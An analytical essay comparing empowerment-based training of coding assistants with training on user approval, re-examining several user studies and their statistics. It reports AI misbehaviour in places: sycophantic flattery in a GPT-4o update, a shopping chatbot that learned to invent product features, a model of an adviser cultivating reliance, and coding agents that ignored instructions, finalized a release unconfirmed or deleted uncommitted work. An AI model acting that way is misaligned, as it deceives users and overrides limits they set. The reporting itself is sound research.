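In Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, Ji and colleagues measured the agent's control only over what it was carrying. They left out its health and hunger because full control over those would include the ability to damage its own health. The agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements without any reward for them, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of its kind. No human took part in these experiments, so they do not show that the restriction would make an assistant more helpful.

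The developer of a coding assistant could count only influence over the program's results. The choice of the list's name would then carry 0 bits and the choice of analysis 1 bit, as in the last column of the table of script choices. An estimator could run both versions of a program on the same data and treat them as equivalent if they printed the same output.

The security check also has 0 bits in that column, because the script prints the same results with the check on or off. Programmers may care about the names too, if colleagues have to read the code. The developer has to decide whether security, readability and speed should also count. Adding any of them requires a judgement about what users value, and an empowerment objective was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

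Leaving out whole variables also doesn't remove trivial differences within those that remain. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that an agent can have unlimited empowerment over a continuous quantity even when all its options are almost equally good. If a programmer can place a chart's label at any of 1,024 positions a hundredth of a millimetre apart, the choice carries 10 bits, although no reader would notice the difference between neighbouring positions. A developer would have to group neighbouring positions, which means deciding how large a difference matters.

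### How imitation limits the damage

Empower is less prone to these problems than AvE or ESR because it imitates text that somebody has already written instead of searching for states in which the user's empowerment is high.

The relabelling result does not apply to Empower's token-level rule. An average and a ranking may carry the same number of bits, but Empower trains the assistant to reproduce whichever one is in the program. An assistant that wrote a ranking wherever programmers had written an average would assign the training examples a very low probability, and further training would correct the error.

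The toggle-board result applies to the rule in a milder form. Empower's estimate counts the choice of a variable's name as influence even if the choice affects no goal, just as empowerment counts the toggles. The assistant may therefore stop at the name when it could have continued. But it gains nothing by creating more names to choose or by making the analysis harder to reach. It could learn to block the analysis only if it were trained on programs in which somebody had done so.

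This protection depends on the quality of the programs, because if most of them contain an unsafe default, the assistant will imitate that too. It also depends on training the assistant by imitation. If a developer instead used reinforcement learning to reward the assistant for the entropy of the user's next choice, the assistant would get 3 bits for stopping before the name and only 1 for stopping before the analysis. It could then increase its reward by steering users towards choices that don't matter.

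## How the two kinds of assistant compare in user studies

No published study appears to have directly compared an assistant trained to empower users with one trained on their acceptances or preferences. The best evidence that real people like the empowerment approach is a study of 18 programmers by Ellis and colleagues. Two larger studies, which did not involve empowerment, tested writing assistants trained with simulated users. They help show how far results from simulations carry over to people.

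### The 18-person study

Ellis and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of two Python problems. In one, a player walks around a square grid, and the program must print the player's position after each command or end the game if the player steps into lava. The other simulates a keyboard with special keys that turn rules on and off, such as doubling every consonant. Participants could run test cases and consult the official Python documentation, but nothing else on the internet. Both problems came with starter code that read the input. Empower is meant to write routine code like this, so it may have had less to do in the study than in an ordinary project.

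Participants first worked on the problem for up to 25 minutes without an assistant. They then worked on the same problem for up to 15 minutes with one assistant, wrote down what they liked and disliked, and did the same with a second assistant. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained with Empower, using a likelihood threshold of η = 4. The other, Base-20, did not have this training, and the editor cut off its suggestions after 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose these two versions because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them, so Base-20 was not a deliberately weak baseline. Empower's threshold therefore depended on people's preferences, even though its training did not. The threshold was much looser than the one in the simulations.

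Participants had already spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before they tried an assistant, so many probably knew what they wanted to write. De Moor and colleagues cite earlier research that found programmers mainly use code completion either to write what they already have in mind faster or to explore possible approaches. The study mostly tested the first use, which suits an assistant that writes predictable code. Someone facing a new problem might get more out of Base-20's longer suggestions, or might be more easily misled by them.

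### What participants preferred

At the end, participants had to rank one assistant above the other on three questions. The first column of p-values comes from Ellis and colleagues, and the second gives their two-sided equivalents.

| Question | Chose Empower | Reported p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you most enjoy using in practice? | 14 of 18 (78%) | 0.015 | 0.031 |
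| Which made more relevant suggestions? | 11 of 18 (61%) | 0.240 | 0.481 |
| Which needed fewer deletions? | 17 of 18 (94%) | 0.00007 | 0.00014 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if everybody chose at random. For the first question, it is the number of ways in which 14 or more of 18 people could choose Empower, divided by the number of possible sets of answers:

(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ = 0.015

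This is a one-sided test, which counts only results in Empower's favour. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in favour of Base-20, which doubles the figure. The two-sided test is safer unless Ellis and colleagues decided in advance to look in only one direction, and they do not mention doing so.

The preference for Empower is narrowly significant at the 5% level in both one-sided and two-sided tests. If one more person had chosen Base-20 instead of Empower, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.096. The 95% confidence interval for the share of programmers who would prefer Empower runs from 52% to 94%.

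The answers about deletions give much stronger evidence of a difference than the answers about relevance, which are compatible with no difference. The deletion answers also concern the repair work that Empower was designed to reduce. At least three people said they would rather use Empower even though they found Base-20's suggestions more relevant. Ellis and colleagues attribute this to Empower's restraint, since both assistants often made relevant suggestions but Empower interrupted less.

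### What the editor recorded

The editor logged every accepted suggestion and every typed character, which gives a more detailed picture.

| Measure | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per user | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

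Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than Base-20, and they were about half as long. Empower suggested roughly 9,100 characters of text per user and Base-20 suggested 27,400 (the product of the first two rows). If participants used the full 15 minutes, Base-20 showed them a new suggestion every 2.7 seconds on average, which is too fast for anyone to read them all while writing a program.

The acceptance rates are low for both assistants. De Moor and colleagues report rates of about 30% for JetBrains' completions and 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022. Commercial editors often filter or delay suggestions, and even a fixed delay raised the acceptance rate considerably in Al Awad and colleagues' deployment. A better editor might therefore have reduced Base-20's disadvantage without any training.

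Base-20 also had little chance to stop in a sensible place. Its suggestions averaged about four characters per permitted token, a typical token length, so it probably reached the 20-token limit most of the time. Participants may have liked where Empower stopped, or only that it stopped sooner. Testing a third assistant with a tighter limit, such as Base-10 from the simulations, would have helped separate these explanations.

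### Checking the acceptance result

Ellis and colleagues report that participants accepted Empower's suggestions more often, with p = 0.0002. They don't name the test, but the figure matches one that pools all the suggestions. Eighteen users with 208 suggestions each make 3,744 for Empower, and 333 each make 5,994 for Base-20. The overall acceptance rate is 6.91%, and the difference between the two assistants in standard errors is

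(0.0808 − 0.0618) / √(0.0691 × 0.9309 × (1/3,744 + 1/5,994)) ≈ 3.6

This gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0002 and a two-sided one of 0.0003.

The calculation treats the 9,738 suggestions as independent, although they all went to the same 18 people. Someone who has decided to ignore an assistant for a while will ignore many suggestions in a row, and these are not separate pieces of evidence. With so many suggestions per person, even a weak correlation has a large effect. If one person's decisions about one assistant have a correlation of 0.01 with one another, beyond anything due to that person's general habits, the two-sided p-value rises to about 0.06.

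A better test would compute the difference between the two acceptance rates for each participant and check whether those 18 differences are consistently positive. De Moor and colleagues similarly treated users, not suggestions, as the units in their significance tests at JetBrains. The acceptance result may well remain significant in a per-participant test, but the published averages are not enough to tell. The p-value of 0.0118 for deleted characters is also hard to check, because it depends on how much deletions varied between suggestions or users.

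### Which assistant supplied more of the code

Empower had a higher acceptance rate than Base-20, but participants may have accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the reported rates are total acceptances divided by total suggestions, each user accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower (208 × 0.0808) and 21 from Base-20 (333 × 0.0618). Base-20's suggestions were also longer on average, so it may have supplied considerably more text.

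Ellis and colleagues do not report how long the accepted suggestions were. The table shows what the results would be if they were as long as the average suggestion.

| Per user | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters accepted | 730 | 1,690 |
| Characters later deleted | 160 | 270 |
| Characters kept | 570 | 1,430 |

On this assumption, participants kept two and a half times as much text from Base-20 as from Empower. They also deleted a smaller share of the text they accepted from Base-20 (16%, compared with 22% for Empower), even though they deleted more characters in total. Empower may therefore have had fewer deleted characters per suggestion only because its suggestions were shorter.

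The assumption may be wrong, because people may have accepted mainly the shorter of Base-20's suggestions. If Empower's accepted suggestions averaged 43.6 characters, participants would have kept more text from Empower only if Base-20's accepted suggestions averaged less than about 41 characters, half the average for all its suggestions.

Keeping more text is not necessarily better, since the user has to read it and some of it may be wrong. But Empower's higher acceptance rate may have come with less help overall, as with JetBrains' filters. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* notes that more suggestions can lead to both more acceptances and more interruptions. In the 18-person study, Empower interrupted users less but probably had fewer suggestions accepted.

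Ellis and colleagues could have measured how well participants programmed with each assistant, since they had test cases for both problems and asked participants to upload their finished files. But they don't report how many programs passed or how long participants took, so it is unknown whether participants did better with Empower than with Base-20. Comparing these results with the unaided attempt would not have shown whether either assistant helped, because participants always made that attempt first and had more time for it.

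### What the comparison left out

The study had no assistant trained on users' reactions to its suggestions. A model trained like Cursor's would probably also have made fewer suggestions than Base-20, and participants might have liked it just as much.

The study also did not compare an assistant that had preference training with one that had none, because both assistants descend from a model that had already been through it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on this family of models, describes six rounds of training. In each round, annotators compared two responses to the same prompt, marked how strongly they preferred the better one, and sometimes edited it further. Meta used these judgements to train a reward model, which picked the best of 10 to 30 responses as fine-tuning examples. Meta then applied direct preference optimization. Most of the details concern the largest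 model, but Meta presents preference training as part of how it made the family's chat models in general.

Empower therefore supplemented preference training rather than replacing it. The earlier training also had little to do with code completion. Only about 7% of the comparisons concerned code, and annotators judged conversational replies rather than suggestions that appear while someone types. Base-20's poor results are weak evidence of what preference training could achieve if annotators or users judged completions.

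The user study also left out the assistants that were trained on the same programs as Empower but with examples of a fixed or random length. Empower's advantage over Base-20 could therefore, in principle, come from training on those programs and not from its stopping rule. The simulations make this less likely, because fixed-length training often made the assistants worse. However, the participants in the user study deleted text, which the simulated programmer could not do.

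In the main experiments, Empower learned from programs written by Gemma rather than by people, and most of the participants still preferred it. Its training evidently taught it something that people liked.

### Why Cursor's figures cannot fill the gap

Jackson and colleagues found that Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate than the model Cursor was already offering to customers. Ellis and colleagues found that Empower made 38% fewer suggestions and had a 31% higher acceptance rate, but they compared it with a general chat model that had no training for the job. Cursor's 28% improvement may have been harder to achieve than Empower's 31% because it was measured against a better model.

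Jackson and colleagues also do not report acceptance rates, so readers can't tell whether users accepted 10% or 40% of the suggestions. Their users worked on their own projects in a finished editor rather than solving a short problem for the second or third time. A comparison of the two training methods would need to apply each to the same starting model and test both versions with similar people in the same editor.

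### CollabLLM: training on simulated conversations

The most similar larger user study tested an assistant trained to consider how a conversation would develop. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary preference training rewards each reply by itself, so models tend to answer immediately even when asking a question first would save trouble later. In their example, which resembles the exam-score case, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The model without CollabLLM training also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. CollabLLM first asks which steps the user wants.

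To train it, Wu and colleagues had a language model play a user with a goal that the assistant could not see. For each possible reply m, they simulated several short continuations of the conversation and took the average score:

Reward(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation)

The score R rises with success at the task and with another language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and falls with the number of tokens the user has to read and write. In most of their training, Wu and colleagues simulated three continuations of each reply and looked two turns ahead. Like the assistants that learned to play Overcooked, CollabLLM is rewarded for later effects. But unlike an empowerment objective, its reward depends on the user's goal, which the simulator has to supply during training.

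Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with one of three assistants: Llama-3.1-8B without extra training, the same model with instructions to ask clarifying questions, or CollabLLM, which was trained from that model. Participants rated the finished document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

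| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document good or better | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

Wu and colleagues also report 17.6% higher user satisfaction with CollabLLM. People using it finished 10.4% sooner than with the untrained model and 15.6% sooner than with the model instructed to ask questions, which implies that the instructions alone made people about 6% slower. One participant complained that the instructed model asked the same questions repeatedly. Ellis and colleagues had worried that clarifying questions would burden users, and they did when the model asked because of its instructions, but an assistant that had learned when to ask saved people time.

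Wu and colleagues don't report group sizes or significance tests, but their percentages are consistent with groups of 61 people for the untrained model and 58 for CollabLLM. With those sizes, the two-sided p-value is about 0.02 for the difference in engagement and about 0.06 for the difference in very good documents. The difference in good documents could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people enjoyed working with CollabLLM is therefore stronger than the evidence that they wrote better documents with it.

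Neither the untrained model nor the instructed one had learned from users' approval of its replies to these tasks, so they are not the most relevant comparisons here. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison in simulation. They trained one version on a language model's judgement of how helpful each reply was, and others on the long-run reward. The long-run versions did better at editing documents, gave the simulated user less to read and were more interactive. This is some evidence against rewarding immediate approval, although language models played both the user and the judge.

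On simulated coding problems, 9.3% of the untrained model's programs were correct, compared with 11.7% to 14.0% for the four versions of CollabLLM. The user study involved no programming.

### A follow-up with better simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, give reason to be careful with results like these. They adapted the same writing tasks for a study of 283 people to test whether the realism of the simulated user matters. They trained several copies of one small model, using language models to score whole conversations, and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a person, and another was a model fine-tuned on what real people had typed to chatbots.

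Each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one at every turn, for at least five turns.

| Comparison | First assistant won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with realistic user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with realistic user, against role-played | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

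Training with the role-played user produced no detectable improvement for real people, even though it raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Suh and colleagues argue that simulated users are too cooperative and predictable, so the assistant never learns to handle people who are vague or change direction.

This does not overturn the CollabLLM result, which came from a larger model with a different reward and rating method. But CollabLLM was also trained with a role-played user, so its benefits may depend on details that another team would find hard to reproduce. Suh and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations, which accounts for one person's choices being related. The analysis of Empower's acceptance result needs to account for this too.

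The follow-up is also relevant to Empower's simulated results. The same language model wrote the training programs and played the programmer, so a large improvement in that setting could shrink or vanish with people. The 18-person study suggests that people like Empower, but no study has tested whether it helps people write correct programs more often.

Empower might also improve if it learned from real people's data, such as code that programmers wrote themselves. However, Suh and colleagues found that realistic users helped least in mathematics and coding, where the difference between the two trained assistants was not statistically significant. They suggest that such tasks often have a correct answer, so success depends more on the model's ability than on how it treats the user. Both problems in the 18-person study were of this kind.

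### What a direct comparison would require

A direct test would probably need far more than 18 people, because two assistants that have both learned restraint should differ less than Empower and Base-20 did. If 60% of programmers preferred one of them, a study of 18 people would have only about a 10% chance of detecting that preference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Raising the chance to 80% would require about 190 people.

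The acceptance-trained assistant would also need many reactions from real users, which university researchers seldom have. A company such as Cursor or GitHub could run the test more easily, since it already collects these reactions and could produce an Empower version from a few thousand programs. GitHub's usual method for testing new models would suit this well. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub randomly assigns users to the old or new version, keeps the rest of the editor the same, and runs most tests for at least a week. It also records how many users accept suggestions on two or more days, which gives some idea whether people keep finding the assistant useful after the first hour.

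## Whether users' approval is a good measure of help

Comparing the two kinds of assistant directly would require a measure of success. The two sides disagree about whether the obvious choice, users' approval, measures help. If people approve of help that weakens their own judgement or control, training on approval will teach an assistant to provide it. Otherwise, approval is an easy and direct way to measure something that empowerment methods can only estimate.

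In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the new version, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may explain only part of it.

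### Conversations that users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* by Sharma and colleagues provides the most extensive evidence. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chat website of the AI company Anthropic. The study treats people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

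This differs from empowerment measured in bits. A programmer who wrongly believes that a script ranks the students is disempowered in this sense, even if every line they type has a large effect on what the script does.

Transcripts rarely show what people value, so Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. One language model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. The table describes the scales and gives the rates of severe cases that Anthropic published.

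| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant validates questionable beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

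Mild cases were much more common than severe ones, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations on each scale. But at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would still carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

Such low rates are difficult to measure accurately. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that figure counts it as agreement when the model rated a case severe and the human rated it moderate. If the procedure wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe on the belief scale, about two-thirds of the cases it rated severe would be errors.

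Sharma and colleagues applied the same scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely to get a thumbs up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subject areas.

Conversations had fewer thumbs up than average when they showed signs that the user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. For example, some people sent a message the assistant had written for them, then came back and said they regretted it. However, people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't discovered the beliefs were false.

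These ratings don't show that people liked the conversations because of the disempowering answers. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. People who ask an assistant to confirm what they already think may be easier to please. Rating is also voluntary, so the sample probably contains too many very good and very bad experiences.

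Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Users in the flagged conversations usually asked for a verdict or a ready-made message and accepted it with little resistance. Anthropic describes them as giving up control voluntarily. Deferring can be sensible, as when a programmer has no opinion about how to format the exam scores and lets the assistant decide. If people defer knowingly, their approval accurately reflects what they want, and an assistant that kept handing decisions back would override that wish.

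The study offers little direct evidence about programming. Software development accounted for about 40% of conversations, but fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The scales were designed to detect delusions and moral dependence, so they would rarely pick up the programmer's choice of an average or a ranking.

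### What a preference model rewards

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, whose training favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers.

They began with 3,600 artificial conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, for example by asking the assistant what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers for each, and another model classified which answers were disempowering. The preference model then scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one was selected from samples of different sizes. Selecting from a larger sample imitates stronger training, because the top answer tends to have a higher score.

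The answers the preference model scored highest were disempowering about as often as the answers in general, even when it had more to choose from. By comparison, if half the answers to a prompt were disempowering, a selector that avoided them whenever possible would pick one only 1 time in 16 when choosing among four.

Ordinary preference training therefore can't be relied on to remove these answers. The preference model didn't strongly favour them either, though the thumbs-up data might have suggested it would. The emphasis on honesty and harmlessness may have offset their appeal, but the test didn't examine the reason. The judge also sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best", so a better judge might have given a different result.

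### Accepting code without checking it

Programmers can approve of a faulty suggestion because they didn't notice the fault, even if they have no wish to defer to anyone. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how carefully students read suggestions from Clover, a code-completion tool that proposes one line at a time. The 55 students in the analysis were taking an introductory Java course and had an hour to solve a standard exercise.

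Clover occasionally inserted an attention check, a suggestion that didn't fit what the student was trying to do, such as a line that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Students failed a check by accepting the suggestion and passed by rejecting it. They didn't know about the checks in advance.

The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when two measures are unrelated.

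| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted with Tab, and share of checks failed | 0.73 |
| Average time before reacting to a suggestion, and share of checks failed | −0.26 |
| Share of suggestions accepted with Tab, and tests passed by the program | −0.10 |
| Share of checks failed, and tests passed by the program | −0.17 |

Students who accepted more suggestions failed far more checks. But the two measures overlap, because a student fails a check by accepting a faulty suggestion. A student who rejected every suggestion without reading it would pass every check. A fairer test of attention would compare how often each student accepted ordinary suggestions with how often they accepted faulty ones.

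The other correlations are weak, and with 55 students they could be due to chance. In particular, students who failed more checks didn't clearly write worse programs. Many may have corrected the faulty lines later, since Hutchison and colleagues found that students edited suggestions immediately after accepting them about as often as they left them unchanged.

Acceptance training has the same overlap, because a faulty line counts as a success if the user doesn't notice the fault. Under Cursor's simplified rewards, showing a faulty line produces a positive reward on average if more than 25% of users accept it. Most of that reward comes from the users who check the least. A correct line would usually get a higher reward, so the danger is greatest when the model can't produce the correct line or when the faulty one looks more convincing.

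### Preferences and speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers' preferences with how quickly they worked. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it measured both in the same experiment. Its 243 participants, mostly students, spent 35 minutes on a series of short tasks. Some had no assistant, while others had either code completion or a chat window.

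The table compares three models. The change in time combines completion and chat, and is relative to an average of 400 seconds per task without an assistant. The acceptance rate covers completion only.

| Model | Change in time per task | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% |

Participants accepted more suggestions from the smaller CodeLlama than from the larger one, although only the larger one appeared to save them time. This is weak evidence by itself, because both the time saving and the difference in acceptance could be due to chance. The results for chat are somewhat stronger. Participants finished tasks about 23% faster with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%), but copied code from a slightly smaller share of its replies.

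GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate and saved the most time, so users' preferences were of some use as a measure of help. But they also reflected things that had little effect on the work. The larger CodeLlama took about 10 seconds to reply in chat, twice as long as the other two models, and participants complained about the wait even though it didn't significantly affect their performance. They also rated chat as more helpful than completion, although they performed about equally well with both.

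### When reliance grows with use

A careful user may become less careful after months with an assistant that is usually right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this mathematically for a system that can only give advice. Its everyday example is a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, then stops checking, and a year later can't find the way alone.

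In the model, ε is the fraction of occasions on which the person does what the adviser recommends instead of acting on their own plan. After each message it becomes

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + g(1 − ε)

where g is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the person's approval of each message. Oberman assumes that approval rises with ε, because people who already rely on an adviser question its answers less.

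The adviser can send the most helpful message, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. In a numerical example, the less helpful message costs 0.1 in immediate approval. It raises ε by 0.01 if the person starts with no reliance, which adds 0.01 to the approval of every later message. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round of delay reduces the value of approval by 5%. The adviser's gain from sending one such message at the start is therefore

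0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …)

with one term for each later message. In a session of 15 messages, the gain is 0.097, which is less than the cost. In a session of 16 messages it is 0.102, so building reliance becomes worthwhile. If the relationship has no fixed end, the adviser does best by sending 64 such messages in a row, after which the person follows its advice 47% of the time. In this example, the person would always choose a hard but valuable task when acting alone, while the adviser recommends an easy, worthless one. The person therefore ends up losing almost half the value.

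Checking the messages one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because a message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person was going to do anyway. Similarly, a programmer could stop reading completions after a long run of correct ones, each worth accepting, and then miss a later mistake.

This could happen with Empower too, because programmers can usually accept predictable text without harm. Empower's training doesn't use approval, so it doesn't reward building reliance, but reliance could still grow as a side effect.

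The simplified form of acceptance training doesn't create this incentive either, because it rewards each suggestion only for the user's immediate reaction. In Oberman's model, an adviser that disregards future approval never gives up approval now to gain reliance later. In the numerical example, an adviser makes that trade only if it values approval one round later at more than about 91% of approval now. A developer who rewarded an assistant for months of continued use would therefore have more reason to worry than one who rewarded single acceptances.

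The model is theoretical, and its result depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval. Without that assumption, building reliance would never be worthwhile. The model also assumes that a person either follows the advice or ignores it, whereas a programmer might read a suggestion and get a better idea from it.

### Asking again after the outcome

Supporters of measuring approval can reply that these problems come from asking users too early. User feedback also includes whether people keep a suggestion, how they rate it later and whether the finished work succeeds. GitHub already counts the accepted characters that users keep for up to five minutes.

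Mozannar and colleagues give this reply some support. They checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama lasted longer than those from the smaller CodeLlama. This pattern matches the differences in working speed better than the acceptance rates do. The comparison covers only three models and the first minute after acceptance, but a developer can collect such data without asking users anything.

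The best evidence for delayed ratings comes from shopping advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the adviser can influence the guess. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. One chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the shopper had found out whether the purchase met a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. A language model supplied all the ratings.

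In simulations, training a chatbot on immediate ratings steadily increased shoppers' satisfaction while their actual benefit fell. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
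| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The actual benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the misleading chatbot and the useful one almost equally, so their immediate approval didn't show which was useful. Their delayed ratings of the two chatbots differed clearly.

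A coding assistant could learn in a similar way if the editor ran the code and showed the output before asking for a rating. The programmer with the exam-score script would see an average, notice that the ranking was missing and rate the suggestion accordingly. Liang and colleagues stress that the adviser must not be able to influence the account of the outcome. Running the code largely meets this condition if the assistant can't also change the tests or the displayed results. But the effects of many design decisions appear only months later, when hundreds of other suggestions may also have contributed to the result.

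There is much less evidence from everyday use. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asks again when it detects a related event. Someone who asked for travel advice might get the second question after receiving a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants gave second ratings for 71 conversations. When trust changed, it usually fell, and participants said they had checked other sources or compared their options again. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence unless the analysis corrected for multiple tests, because participants rated six qualities. The extension didn't track programming.

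Waiting doesn't help if the user never discovers the mistake. The people who adopted false beliefs on Claude.ai continued to give high ratings, and a programmer who never learns that a security check is missing will keep the unsafe line of code. An automatic security test could catch that mistake, but it would measure something the developer had decided was important, whether or not the user approved.

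### The vote for Empower

Supporters of empowerment also rely on users' approval as evidence. The main evidence that Empower helps real people is that 78% of the 18 programmers in its user study said they would most enjoy using it. People's preferences also influenced the choice of Empower's likelihood threshold. If approval is a poor measure of help, the evidence for Empower is weaker too.

One reason to trust the vote more than a single press of the Tab key is that participants had written code with each assistant and experienced some of the consequences of accepting bad suggestions. Another is that Empower's training hadn't rewarded it for winning votes. A rating can be fairly informative until a developer trains a model to maximize it. This happened with the shopping chatbots, whose ratings and actual benefit diverged during training.

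Even so, people rated the useful and misleading shopping chatbots nearly the same until they learned the outcome. The programmers who voted for Empower had seen more of the outcome than those shoppers, but their votes don't show which assistant led to better programs. Ellis and colleagues could check whether participants tended to prefer the assistant with which they passed more tests.

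## Extending the method from code completion to agents

A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language and works through it by reading and editing files and running commands. Code completion returns control to the user after every suggestion, but an agent may act many times before the user sees anything. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that each request led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Most turns are still short. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions that programmers agreed to share, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

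Long chains of actions, like long stretches of code, are hard to predict. At η = 0.32, Empower requires a combined probability above 80%, so each action in a chain of 10 would need to be about 98% likely.

A wrong action also tends to do more damage than a wrong line of code, because the agent builds on it. Suppose a teacher asks an agent to summarize the exam scores, and the agent assumes this means averages. It may add a column of averages to the school's database, build a web page to display them and test the page before the teacher can say they wanted a ranking.

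In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found many cases of this kind. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for places where a developer had corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 episodes. In 27% of them, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those cases, the request had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible choice. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got endless scrolling instead of separate pages to click through.

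In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Better stopping points would help little in most of these cases, because the developer had already made the decision and told the agent.

In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. In 11 episodes, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, usually after crossing a limit the developer had set. One agent finalized a release without confirmation, and another deleted uncommitted work. The logs include only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the conversation.

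### Taking the steps a user would take anyway

Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could infer when the user's next action is predictable and take it automatically. For example, if a programmer runs the tests after every edit, the agent would run them without being asked. The researchers expect that developers could train such agents by configuring the scoring model for the relevant kind of work. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a language-model agent this way.

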